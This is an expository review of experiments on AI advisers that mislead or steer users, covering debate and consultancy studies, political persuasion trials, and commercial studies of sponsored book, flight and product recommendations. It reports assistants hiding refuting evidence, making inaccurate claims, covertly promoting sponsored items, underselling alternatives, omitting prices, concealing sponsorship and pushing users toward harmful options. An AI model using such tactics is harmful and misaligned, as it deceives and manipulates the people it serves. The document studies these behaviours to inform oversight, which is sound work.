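Khan and colleagues read every transcript that had led a human judge to the wrong answer. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence from the consultant. Only 14% involved a judge who accepted the consultant's answer without plausible evidence. Most of the misled judges were not especially gullible, because the consultant had shown them real passages that seemed to support its answer and avoided the ones that would have refuted it.

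Judges asked for the missing passages, but if a consultant produced nothing that contradicted its answer, the judge couldn't tell whether it was hiding something or the story contained no such passage. An honest consultant would also have had nothing to show. The same difficulty limits what a listener can infer from silence when they don't know what the speaker knows. In the New York experiment, careful questioning sometimes brought out the right passage, but failing to get key evidence still contributed to 52% of the mistakes in human consultancies.

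In a debate, the opponent can quote the missing passage, but the judge depends on the opponent's skill. In 67% of the failed debates that Khan and colleagues examined, the debater with the correct answer chose its quotations badly. Often it left out a passage from the story that would have settled the question.

### Whether the judge's own questions help

Khan and colleagues also compared two versions of consultancy. In the interactive version, the human judge questioned the consultant between rounds. In the static version, GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions and the human judge only read the finished transcript. The researchers found no significant difference between the two, so being able to pursue their own doubts gave judges no measurable advantage. This comparison doesn't show how judges would have done if nobody had asked any questions.

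The debates provide a cleaner comparison because the static version contained no questions from a judge. Human judges who could question the debaters were exactly as accurate as those who could only read. Khan and colleagues found this surprising, since questions should let judges direct the debate toward whatever they are unsure about. Perhaps questions didn't help because the opposing debater had already raised the judges' objections. If so, they could still be useful with a single adviser, when nobody else is there to object.

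Longer questioning has given mixed results in experiments where a language model played the judge. In consultancies of up to six rounds, Khan and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the number of rounds. The consultant became less convincing whether it was right or wrong. Since accuracy still rose, false answers must have lost more support than true ones, which means the extra rounds increased the truth advantage. The researchers suggest that asking more questions made the judge less inclined to agree with whatever the consultant told it.

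*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) did not find this benefit. The researchers tested nine sets of questions on subjects such as reading comprehension, mathematics, logic and science, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the main adviser and four different models as judges. Accuracy did not change significantly when they cut the conversation from three turns to one, which left the judge no chance to follow up on an answer.

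Model judges are convenient simulated users, but are probably easier to mislead than people. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, model judges were right in 54% of consultancies and human judges in 78%. Before training their own judge, the self-play researchers found that GPT-4-Turbo agreed with a consultant 72% of the time, even though the consultant was right only half the time. It must therefore have accepted at least 44% of the false answers, even if it accepted every true one.

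### What makes a single adviser more dangerous

Khan and colleagues made consultants more persuasive by choosing each argument from a larger number of drafts. This helped consultants with false answers more than those with true ones, and model judges became less accurate. The researchers attribute this to the consultant models' earlier training, which had already made them good at defending correct answers and left more room for improvement in defending wrong ones. In debates, by contrast, greater persuasiveness helped debaters with the correct answer more, and judges became more accurate.

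The self-play study trained a small language model, Llama 3 8B, to persuade a model judge. Training it to win debates raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, but training it as a lone consultant brought no comparable improvement. Kenton and colleagues also found that stronger debaters led to more accurate judgements, although the effect was small and less consistent outside reading comprehension. These results are worrying for someone who consults only one assistant, because a developer could make the assistant more persuasive without making it more truthful.

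These consultants all argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned them. In everyday use, an assistant more often argues for the answer it would have given anyway, which is usually right but sometimes wrong. Kenton and colleagues studied this by looking only at consultancies in which Gemini 1.5 Pro had been assigned the same answer it gave when asked directly. On questions about a text that the judge couldn't see, the model's own answer was right 88% of the time.

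The consultant convinced the judges equally well whether its chosen answer was right or wrong, so the truth advantage had almost disappeared. A judge who always agreed with the consultant would still be right on 88% of the hidden-text questions, without ever catching a mistake. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the consultant chose wrongly on harder questions, where a mistake is also harder for the judge to notice, so the equal persuasiveness doesn't show that falsehoods are generally as easy to defend as truths.

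When a second model argued against the chosen answer, judges caught far more of the wrong choices but also rejected some of the right ones. Suppose an assistant gives 88 right answers and 12 wrong ones, and an opponent persuades the user to reject a tenth of the right answers. The user loses about nine right answers, so the opponent has to expose at least nine of the 12 mistakes to offset that loss. On the hidden-text questions, judges were more accurate overall with the consultant alone. A second adviser is therefore most useful when there is a substantial chance that the first is wrong, as there would be if a sponsor had chosen the target answer.

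### Hearing the other side without a debate

A second adviser can help by presenting evidence that the first left out, or by attacking the first adviser's arguments. To separate these benefits, the self-play researchers used what they call double consultancy. Two copies of the consultant argue for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments, and the judge reads both cases together. As in the study's debates, the judge asks no questions.

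Double consultancy closed most of the gap in accuracy between debate and single-adviser consultancy. This suggests that the judge benefited mainly from seeing a case for each answer, and less from rebuttal. The researchers had trained the consultants to persuade a judge on their own and the debaters to win debates, so some of the remaining gap could be due to this difference in training.

A user could try something similar by asking for the best case for the other answer in a separate conversation, ideally with a different company's assistant. Using the same assistant is less promising if its operator has set a target answer, because it might not try to win for the other side, as both consultants in the experiment did for theirs. For example, a sponsored shopping assistant asked to defend a rival's laptop could offer weak arguments that make the sponsor's laptop look even better.

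Asking other people may also help. When Khan and colleagues combined the answers of several human judges and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy in debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Pooling also improved accuracy in consultancies, probably because the researchers had assigned the consultant's answer at random for each judgement, so a group of judges had usually heard from consultants on both sides. Most users wouldn't have this advantage. If everyone consults an assistant with the same target answer, their mistakes are likely to favour that answer.

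### Judges who can see the source

Most of these judges couldn't read the story, so the results may apply only to users who can't look things up. Kenton and colleagues' reading tasks lend this some support. Every model judge was most accurate when it received the article and answered without an adviser. Even a weak model did better by reading the source than by relying on the parts that stronger models reported. A user who can find and understand a document that settles the question would probably do better to read it than to question the assistant further.

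*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* describes earlier experiments in which human judges had 90 seconds to look at the source passage and then read a debate of one or two turns. The debates didn't significantly improve the judges' accuracy, possibly because the judges learned more from skimming the passage than from the debaters' short excerpts and so paid little attention to the arguments. Because these experiments had two advisers, they don't show whether 90 seconds of reading would protect someone from a single misleading adviser.

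Judges can also go wrong when they have the same information as the adviser. On Kenton and colleagues' tasks of this kind, such as mathematics and logic problems, judges were less accurate with a single consultant than with two debaters. When Gemini 1.5 Pro acted as both judge and adviser on these problems, it did worse after a debate than when it answered alone, and worst after a consultancy. On questions about images, judges were also significantly less accurate after a consultancy than when they answered without help.

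So the lack of a source text can't be the whole explanation, at least for model judges. Looking something up helps when the answer is written down, but some questions require the user to follow an argument correctly. Kenton and colleagues examined twelve debates about logic puzzles in which their strongest judge chose the wrong answer. In eleven, the judge made a logical error, often after the losing debater had pointed out the flaw in its opponent's case.

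In some ways the human judges were better protected than ordinary users. They knew that the adviser might be defending a false answer, and Khan and colleagues had trained them and dropped those whose written explanations were poor. The judges also had the quotation checker. Khan and colleagues point out that without it, an adviser could have invented a version of the story in which its answer was true.

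The researchers used model judges to test how much the checker helped. The judges' accuracy fell when advisers could argue but not supply checked quotations. Accuracy was higher when advisers could supply only quotations than when they could do both, because arguing let advisers with false answers explain the quotations to their advantage.

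## Experiments on political and other contested opinions

The story experiments had an answer key, but questions such as whether a country should raise its minimum wage don't, so researchers assign the assistant a side and measure how far users move toward it. Users who change their opinions have not necessarily made an error. Argyle's *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* describes an ideal in which voters weigh evidence for a range of views and change their minds when they find a better argument. This works only if they can get reliable information about many positions.

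A shift in users' opinions is more worrying when it depends on who chose the side the assistant argues. If researchers toss a coin to decide whether an assistant argues for or against a policy, and users move toward whichever side it argues, then the coin partly determines what those users now believe. The experiments can measure this effect, but they can't identify which users ended up with the worse opinion.

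In most of the studies, people rate how much they agree with a statement, from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation. The effect is the average difference from a control group that had no persuasive conversation. An effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10 or that a fifth of users moved by 50. Without a conversation, opinions barely change over the length of a survey. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, the control group's first and second answers had a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match.

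### Model size, training and instructions

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults each talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told each model which position to argue for. Participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

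For comparison, some people only read a 200-word message written by the same model. GPT-4o's message moved readers 6.1 points toward the assigned side, and a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points further than the message did. GPT-4.5's message moved readers 6.9 points, and a conversation moved people 3.6 points further. People who could object and ask questions therefore moved more than people who could only read. Some of the difference may come from length, since seven turns hold far more argument than 200 words.

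Other researchers have not always found this gain. In two trials with about 800 Americans each, *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) found that a chatbot reduced polarisation about as much as a static text did. Those samples are much smaller, and the aim was to bring people closer together rather than move them to one side. Even so, being able to talk back didn't make participants any harder to influence.

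Hackenburg and colleagues then varied the assistant to learn what made it more persuasive.

| Change to the assistant | Extra movement toward the assigned side |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | 1.6 points |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 3.5 points |
| Sending the most persuasive of several drafts (open models) | 2.3 points |
| Sending the most persuasive of several drafts (commercial models) | 0.6 points |
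| Instructions to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| Information about the user | 0.4 points |

The gain from size is an average across all the models. Among commercial models alone, the researchers found no reliable gain, probably because companies refine their models differently after initial training. The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be the same size, yet the difference between them was more than twice the gain expected from a tenfold increase in computing power.

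Hackenburg and colleagues used more than 56,000 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict how much each reply would change the user's opinion. At every turn the assistant wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest score. They report that this raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, making it as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A persuasive assistant therefore doesn't have to be one of the largest models. Training models to imitate the most successful dialogues made no significant difference.

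Personalisation did less than many had feared. The researchers gave some models the user's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also details such as age and party affiliation, but no method added more than one point. Adapting to the user may still help, because even a model without this information can read what the user writes during the conversation.

The researchers also compared eight sets of instructions. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people 8.3 points, while one told to focus on facts and evidence moved them 10.6. Models told to appeal to the user's moral values, or to use deep canvassing, which relies on listening and sharing experiences, persuaded people less than the model told only to be persuasive.

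### More claims and less accuracy

Most changes that made assistants more persuasive also increased the number of factual claims they made. When instructed to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across instructions, each additional claim was associated with a further shift in opinion of about 0.3 points.

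Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. But the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use facts. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

The researchers estimated that an assistant combining the most effective model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 points if they disagreed at the start. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, of which about seven (30%) would be inaccurate. In the average condition, assistants made 5.6 claims, of which about one was inaccurate.

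False claims don't seem to have made these assistants more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. The falsehoods may just be a by-product of producing so many claims, but users still hear them.

### AI against expert humans

If persuasion depends on supplying many claims quickly, language models should have an advantage over people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether their partner was human or AI. Most of the conversations were about ten UK policy proposals. In the table, "random" laypeople are ordinary online survey workers, and selected laypeople are roughly the top tenth from a tournament of 1,154.

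| Persuader | Movement toward the assigned side | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the ten proposals themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. For coaching, they spent another eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They made 54% more factual claims afterwards, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was not statistically significant.

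Among people who initially opposed the assigned position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the different groups of humans. This is the nearest equivalent here to persuader success. About half of the opponents who talked to the AI still didn't switch sides.

The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, whereas a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12 and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. People also rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less. Their sense of being understood fell only about half as much, so charm was probably not the AI's main advantage.

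In the final experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, canvassers experienced in raising money for the charity increased donations by about 7 pence, and the AI increased them by about 21 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizeable effects in experiments that asked people to sign petitions. However, changes in opinion may not reliably predict changes in behaviour. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that earlier work found no correlation between the two, and that conversations full of information were less effective at producing political action.

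### Why questions don't keep up

Suppose a user talks to the most persuasive assistant that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues describe, and questions one claim in each of seven messages. The assistant makes about 22 claims, seven of them false. If the user picks claims at random, they will probably question two of the false ones and leave five unchallenged. The assistant's answers will also contain new claims.

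People seem to be bad at recognising which claims they should question. In the experiments with expert humans, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up. Participants' answers were almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (correlation 0.05). The feeling of having learned a lot was as closely associated with false claims as with true ones.

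Finding a false claim may not help the user much anyway. Unlike a long calculation, a case for a policy doesn't necessarily fail when one part of it is false, so the assistant can give up one statistic and keep the rest. If each claim really added 0.3 points and the effects added up, a user who disproved three claims would undo about one point of a 16-point shift.

It isn't clear why the number of claims matters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest that each claim may persuade a little, that a longer list is more likely to include the argument a person finds convincing, or that people treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. If the last explanation is right, asking the assistant more questions could make its case seem stronger, as long as it always has another fact to offer.

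### Voters who expected persuasion

Views of a presidential candidate are often more settled than views of a policy. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) studied the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In each, they randomly assigned people to talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates.

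The US experiment had more than 2,000 participants, and conversations took about six minutes. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that the model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. The model arguing for Donald Trump moved opinion more than two points toward him, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The effects averaged about ten points in Canada and Poland, and were between 10 and 14 points in a smaller American experiment on legalising psychedelics. The effects for Harris and Trump may have been smaller because most Americans already knew a great deal about both candidates and had made up their minds.

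Even the American effects are larger than those usually found for video adverts. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so this was steering rather than luring. People who know that an advocate will praise a candidate whatever the facts, and who know how good a case it can make for anyone, should not move toward that candidate on average. The voters did move, perhaps because they underestimated how much a language model can find to say for either side.

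Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the chatbots gave less reliable facts when they supported right-wing positions, even with explicit instructions to be truthful. A voter who asked a sensible factual question could therefore get a worse answer because of the side the researchers had assigned to the chatbot.

### Users who notice a slant

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, studied a situation closer to luring. They told 299 American Democrats and Republicans that they would be using AI language models, but not that some of the models had a hidden instruction to respond as a liberal or a conservative. All the versions were based on GPT-3.5, now an old model.

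In one task, participants learned about obscure topics such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. Democrats who used the conservative assistant became more favourable to conservative topics than those who used the neutral one, and Republicans who used the liberal assistant became less favourable. On topics that liberals usually support, the liberal assistant had no more effect than the supposedly neutral one, because the neutral one also moved people towards supporting them.

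In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four services. They proposed a budget, received the assistant's comments, asked questions and then made a final decision. Democrats who used the conservative assistant cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and welfare by 2.7, and gave more to veterans and public safety. Republicans who used the liberal assistant cut public safety by 6.6 points and gave more to education and welfare.

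After both tasks, Fisher and colleagues asked participants whether the assistant had been biased. Of those who had used a biased one, 54% said it probably or definitely was. The researchers could not detect any difference between how far these people had moved and how far the rest had.

This evidence is weaker than it may seem. Only 101 people noticed the bias, and the researchers warn that their sample may have been too small to reveal a difference. They also asked about bias at the end, so some participants may have become suspicious only after making their decisions, or when they read the question. Still, the result makes it risky to assume that users are safe once they realise an assistant is slanted.

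Users who notice a slant also still lack the information it left out. In the budget task, the liberal, conservative and neutral assistants used similar persuasion techniques but emphasised different things. The conservative one talked more about security, for example, and the liberal one more about fairness and equality. A user who recognised the conservative slant would still have to work out what a balanced adviser would have said about schools.

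Participants seldom asked questions designed to find this out. In the first task, 81% began by asking what the topic was, and many then asked for its pros and cons. Those questions are sensible for a neutral source, but a biased assistant can slant its answers. In the budget task, 48% asked for the assistant's opinion. Participants sent only about five of the twenty messages allowed, on average.

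In *The AI's Poker Face*, spoken conversations with models that took a particular stance shifted people's opinions, even though the researchers had not explicitly told the models to persuade anyone. One stance had an especially strong effect, including on people who had disagreed with it at first.

### Conspiracy theories in both directions

Persuasion can also help people give up false beliefs. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite earlier work in which dialogues with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories, with a follow-up after two months. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) studied theories about events that are still developing, which are harder to address because much of the evidence a model might cite does not exist yet.

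The same kind of conversation can also promote conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue either for or against conspiracy theories. They concluded that people are not inherently less susceptible to a misleading AI than to an informative one. Arguments against the theories more often produced very large changes in belief, which is limited evidence that truth has an advantage. Those arguments also improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while arguments for the theories had little effect on them.

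Later corrections reversed the harm, so the false beliefs were not especially hard to change. But the researchers provided those corrections. Someone whose usual assistant promotes a conspiracy theory would need to get a correction from another source.

Instructing the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, whereas fabricated facts didn't make political arguments more persuasive. The results may differ because most policies have plenty of true points in their favour and false conspiracy theories have few. If so, a rule against false claims would restrict an assistant that promotes conspiracy theories much more than one that steers users toward a particular tax policy.

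### Comparing influence with deliberation

Some influence is welcome, and researchers need a way to recognise it on questions with no agreed answer. *DeliberationBench* (2026) proposes deliberative polls as a standard. In these polls, organisers gather a cross-section of the public, give them balanced information, let them discuss the issues with one another and with experts, and record how their opinions change. The benchmark compares these changes with those that language models cause on the same questions. If the two are similar in direction and across topics and groups of people, there is some reason to think the models influence people much as informed discussion does.

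The benchmark is limited, as its designers acknowledge, because an assistant could produce the same change of opinion as a deliberative poll by quite different means. For example, an operator might choose a target answer that happens to match the poll's result, and the assistant could then lead users to it with false claims. The comparison also works better for an assistant's ordinary behaviour than for its behaviour when assigned a side. If two assistants move people in opposite directions on the same policy, at most one of them can match the poll.

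It can also be hard to say whether a user who becomes less certain has been helped. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes a two-wave experiment with 1,968 people, in which GPT-4 tried to strengthen or weaken their political attitudes and succeeded only in weakening them. Someone who becomes less sure may have discovered that an issue is more complicated than they thought, or may have lost confidence in a well-founded belief.

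### After weeks and months

Opinions partly return to where they were before the conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In Walter's trials, the reduction in polarisation was still present after a month. In the later experiments with expert humans, 2,782 people gave their opinions again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

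These follow-ups measure how long the effect of a brief contact lasts, but not what happens to someone who consults the same assistant every week. Suppose one conversation a month moves a user 9 points, and 40% of the total shift survives until the next. If every conversation worked as well as the first, the shift measured just after each one would level off at 15 points. In practice, later conversations might have less effect, because the user might grow wary or might already have heard all the convincing arguments.

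Carrillo and colleagues' trial held four weekly sessions on one topic, which is closer to extended contact than a single conversation. According to its title, models can persuade only psychologically susceptible people on societal issues, a less alarming result than the averages from single conversations. But the researchers relied partly on participants' own accounts of how much they had changed, and four scheduled sessions differ greatly from months of ordinary use. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations among the questions for future research.

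### Whether people would talk for this long

Most of these experiments used paid volunteers who had agreed to discuss a topic. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues see this as perhaps the most important limit on their results, because long conversations full of information may be rare unless people are paid to have them. Many people have little interest in politics, and a campaign's chatbot must compete for their attention with everything else on their phones. For mass persuasion, the number of people who hear a message can matter more than how persuasive it is.

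This objection is strong for a campaign that has to get voters to start a conversation, but weaker for an assistant that people already consult. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, and that some of those conversations are about politics. A user who asks such an assistant to explain a ballot proposal is already giving it the attention that a campaign would have to compete for.

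Steering can work without a long conversation. In the experiments with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, a static 200-word message had about two thirds of the effect of a full conversation. An assistant can easily fit that many words into its first answer.

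## Experiments in which the assistant has a stake in the user's choice

Voters can tell which side a chatbot is on when it praises one candidate for president, but someone who asks a shopping assistant for a good historical novel has no reason to suspect that it favours a particular book. The assistant picks a few books out of thousands, asks what the reader usually likes, describes each book and responds to any doubts. If a publisher has paid for one of the books, the assistant can favour it at each of these steps without saying anything false.

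### Choosing a book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 US ebook readers each chose a book to receive after the study, from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles. One in five of the books each reader saw was sponsored. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random from those that matched the reader's search, so on average they suited the reader as well as the rest did.

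One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The other groups talked to an assistant that ran on one of five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one version, the assistant showed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. In the other three, it had instructions to persuade the user to choose a sponsored book. In one of these three, users saw a warning and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book. In another, the assistant had instructions to hide what it was doing.

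The table shows how often people chose a sponsored book, which would happen 20% of the time by chance. The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| How participants chose | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
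| Assistant told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Assistant told to persuade, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a neutral conversation made no significant difference to the share of people who chose a sponsored book. That share more than doubled when the models were instructed to persuade, with no significant differences between the five models.

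People in the chat groups could ask questions, turn books down and request others, yet most of those who talked to the openly enthusiastic assistant still ended up with a sponsored book. The experiment doesn't show how much the conversation contributed, because no group read the same persuasive descriptions on a static page. The researchers also asked participants not to look the books up online, which removed the most obvious outside check.

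It is hard to say how much participants lost by being steered. After choosing, they could keep the book or take one dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as evidence that the assistant had created real interest, reasoning that people who had merely given in would have taken the money. But a glowing description can raise a reader's expectations without making the book better. Participants who used an assistant were more satisfied with the experience than those who used the search page, but they were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to say they would read it.

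The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the dollar again. The share of people who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups, a drop of about one-seventh. Most people who had first kept the book still kept it after learning how the assistant had promoted it. The change in the search group could have been due to chance.

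### Underselling the alternatives

Salvi and colleagues had three language models label the assistants' tactics in all 1,207 persuasion conversations, and counted a tactic only when all three agreed. The assistants nearly always described sponsored books in superlatives. They also linked sponsored books to the reader's tastes far more often than they did other books. They rarely gave praise that was demonstrably false.

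Assistants often added caveats to unsponsored books or gave them dull descriptions, and these were the tactics most closely associated with people choosing a sponsored book. For example, if a reader asked for a gripping mystery set in Tudor England, the assistant might write a paragraph on how well the sponsored novel fits the reader's love of court intrigue, then call an unsponsored one "a solid historical novel, though slow in places". When only the unsponsored books received caveats, people chose a sponsored book 21 percentage points more often than when the assistant treated both kinds alike, with other tactics held constant. The equivalent difference was 19 points for dull descriptions and 12 for appeals to the reader's tastes.

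These figures are correlations, because each assistant chose its own tactics during the conversation. A reader who liked the sponsored book from the start may have prompted the assistant to say more about it. Superlatives had no detectable link with success, but few conversations lacked them, so there was little to compare against.

Underselling may be the more powerful tactic, and it is also harder for a user to resist. Anyone can recognize gushing praise, but a reader who hasn't heard of the rival novel can't tell what a fairer description of it would have included. The judges in the story experiments had the same problem when a consultant avoided the passages that would have refuted its answer.

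An assistant can also steer users by choosing which options to bring up. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested this with 23 models acting as flight-booking assistants. The system prompt encouraged, but didn't require, the models to favour airlines that paid a commission. Given a cheap flight and a much more expensive sponsored one, 18 of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

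When scripted users in a study by Wu and colleagues asked to book with a particular airline, every model sometimes interrupted to suggest a sponsored alternative. Some models left out prices when a comparison would have made the sponsored flight look bad. Many also did not disclose that their recommendation was sponsored, including GPT-5.1 in 89% of the cases examined and Claude Opus 4.5 in 98%. Because the study did not involve real customers, it shows what an assistant might do when its operator hints that it should promote sponsored options, but not how many people would buy the sponsored ticket.

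### Asking questions and answering objections

In the formal model of laptop shopping, an assistant could steer a user just by the order of its questions. Real assistants can also use what the user tells them. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) gives an invented example of a customer who wants a leather bag. The assistant suggests a slightly more expensive fabric one and asks whether the customer carries a laptop. When the customer says yes, it offers a matching laptop sleeve. The customer wants only the bag, so the assistant mentions good reviews and a limited-time offer. When the customer hesitates, the assistant says the sleeve gives extra protection and adds a 10% discount, and the customer buys both the bag and the sleeve.

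It was reasonable for the assistant to ask about the laptop, since the answer affects which bag would be suitable, but the question also gave it something new to sell, the sleeve. Each time the customer refused, the assistant offered another reason to buy, whereas a customer who ignored an advertisement for the sleeve would have heard nothing more about it.

Werner and colleagues also ran an early experiment on this kind of steering. Participants talked to a shopping assistant based on GPT-4 and then made a hypothetical choice between two products. The assistant asked what they were looking for and subtly promoted one product, and the researchers varied which one. It had instructions not to lie. The researchers estimate that about 36% of participants would have chosen the other product if the assistant had promoted that one instead.

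This is good evidence that the assistant's side affected people's choices, but it doesn't show which part of the conversation was responsible. Neither Werner and colleagues nor Salvi and colleagues compared an assistant that asked questions with an otherwise identical one that didn't, so an assistant that asked nothing might have steered people just as well with its descriptions.

### Noticing the sponsor

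In the experiment by Werner and colleagues, 61% of participants noticed that the assistant was trying to steer them. The steering still had a significant effect on them, although the effect was stronger among those who did not notice. This broadly agrees with the political budget experiment, in which people who recognised that the assistant was slanted seemed to move about as far as everyone else.

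Far fewer people noticed the steering when they were choosing books. Bias was reported by 22% of those who talked to the plain persuading assistant and 15% of those whose assistant had instructions to hide it. Enthusiasm for one product is probably easier to spot when there are only two to choose from. People who suspected the book assistant were usually right about which books it was promoting. With the plain persuading assistant, 80% of the books they named were sponsored.

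Hiding the persuasion made it less effective. Users chose sponsored books about 41 percentage points more often than chance with the plain persuading assistant, and about 21 points more often with the covert one. The covert assistants wrote more evenly about the books and appealed less often to the reader's tastes. Differences in tactics and wording statistically accounted for nearly all of the gap between the two versions. A company worried about getting caught might still accept the smaller effect, particularly because users who learned about the steering thought less of the books they had chosen.

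The researchers had predicted that labels would make people less likely to choose sponsored books. With the warning and labels, 55.5% of people chose one, compared with 61.2% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment had about 400 people in each group and was designed to detect differences of around ten points, so it may have missed a smaller benefit. Even with the warning and labels, people chose sponsored books more than twice as often as those who used the search page.

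The labels made the assistant's steering open, but it used nearly the same tactics as before and sometimes presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality. Salvi and colleagues suspect that readers took the label as a fact about the book and didn't use it to discount the assistant's advice. A reader can learn from a label that somebody paid to promote one book, but not that the assistant has undersold the other four. Interfaces that point out the tactics themselves might do more to help readers notice the underselling.

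The labelled group's low detection score may partly reflect how participants understood the question, which asked about bias or promotional steering. Some may have felt that a promotion they had been warned about didn't count. But when the researchers explained the full purpose of the study, people in this group gave up their books as often as people who had seen no labels. They apparently learned something from the explanation that they had not learned from the labels.

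### Advice that leaves the user worse off

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used target answers that were clearly bad for the user, unlike a randomly sponsored novel, which is fairly harmless. Each of the 233 participants considered three imaginary situations, either about purchases, such as buying a fitness tracker, or about emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend.

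Every situation had one good option and three harmful ones. For purchases, the harmful options were a product with signs of an online scam, one over budget, and one with a low initial price but expensive subscription fees. For emotional problems, they were withdrawing, venting without trying to solve anything, and blaming oneself. Participants rated the options, talked to an assistant based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

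The neutral assistant was told to help the user. The manipulative assistant had a hidden target, which was to get the user to choose a particular harmful option. It was told it would earn 100 points if the user chose that option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third assistant had the same target and a list of eleven psychological tactics, including flattery, false urgency and guilt. The table shows how users' preferences changed, as a share of all situations they considered.

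| Type of decision | Assistant | Moved to a harmful option | Moved toward the good option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% |
| Purchases | Manipulative | 61.4% | 5.3% |
| Purchases | Manipulative with listed tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems | Neutral | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Emotional problems | Manipulative | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Emotional problems | Manipulative with listed tactics | 41.5% | 13.0% |

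The paper's abstract gives different figures for purchases, with harmful moves in 62.3% of cases for the manipulative assistant and 35.8% for the neutral one. In both sets of figures, the hidden target raised the rate by at least 26 percentage points.

Not all of these moves made the user worse off, since the researchers also counted switches from one harmful option to another. Users of the neutral assistant made such moves too, perhaps because of unprompted biases in GPT-4o. Users of the manipulative assistants also mostly missed out on a benefit, shown in the last column. The neutral assistant helped people toward the good option in about three situations out of ten.

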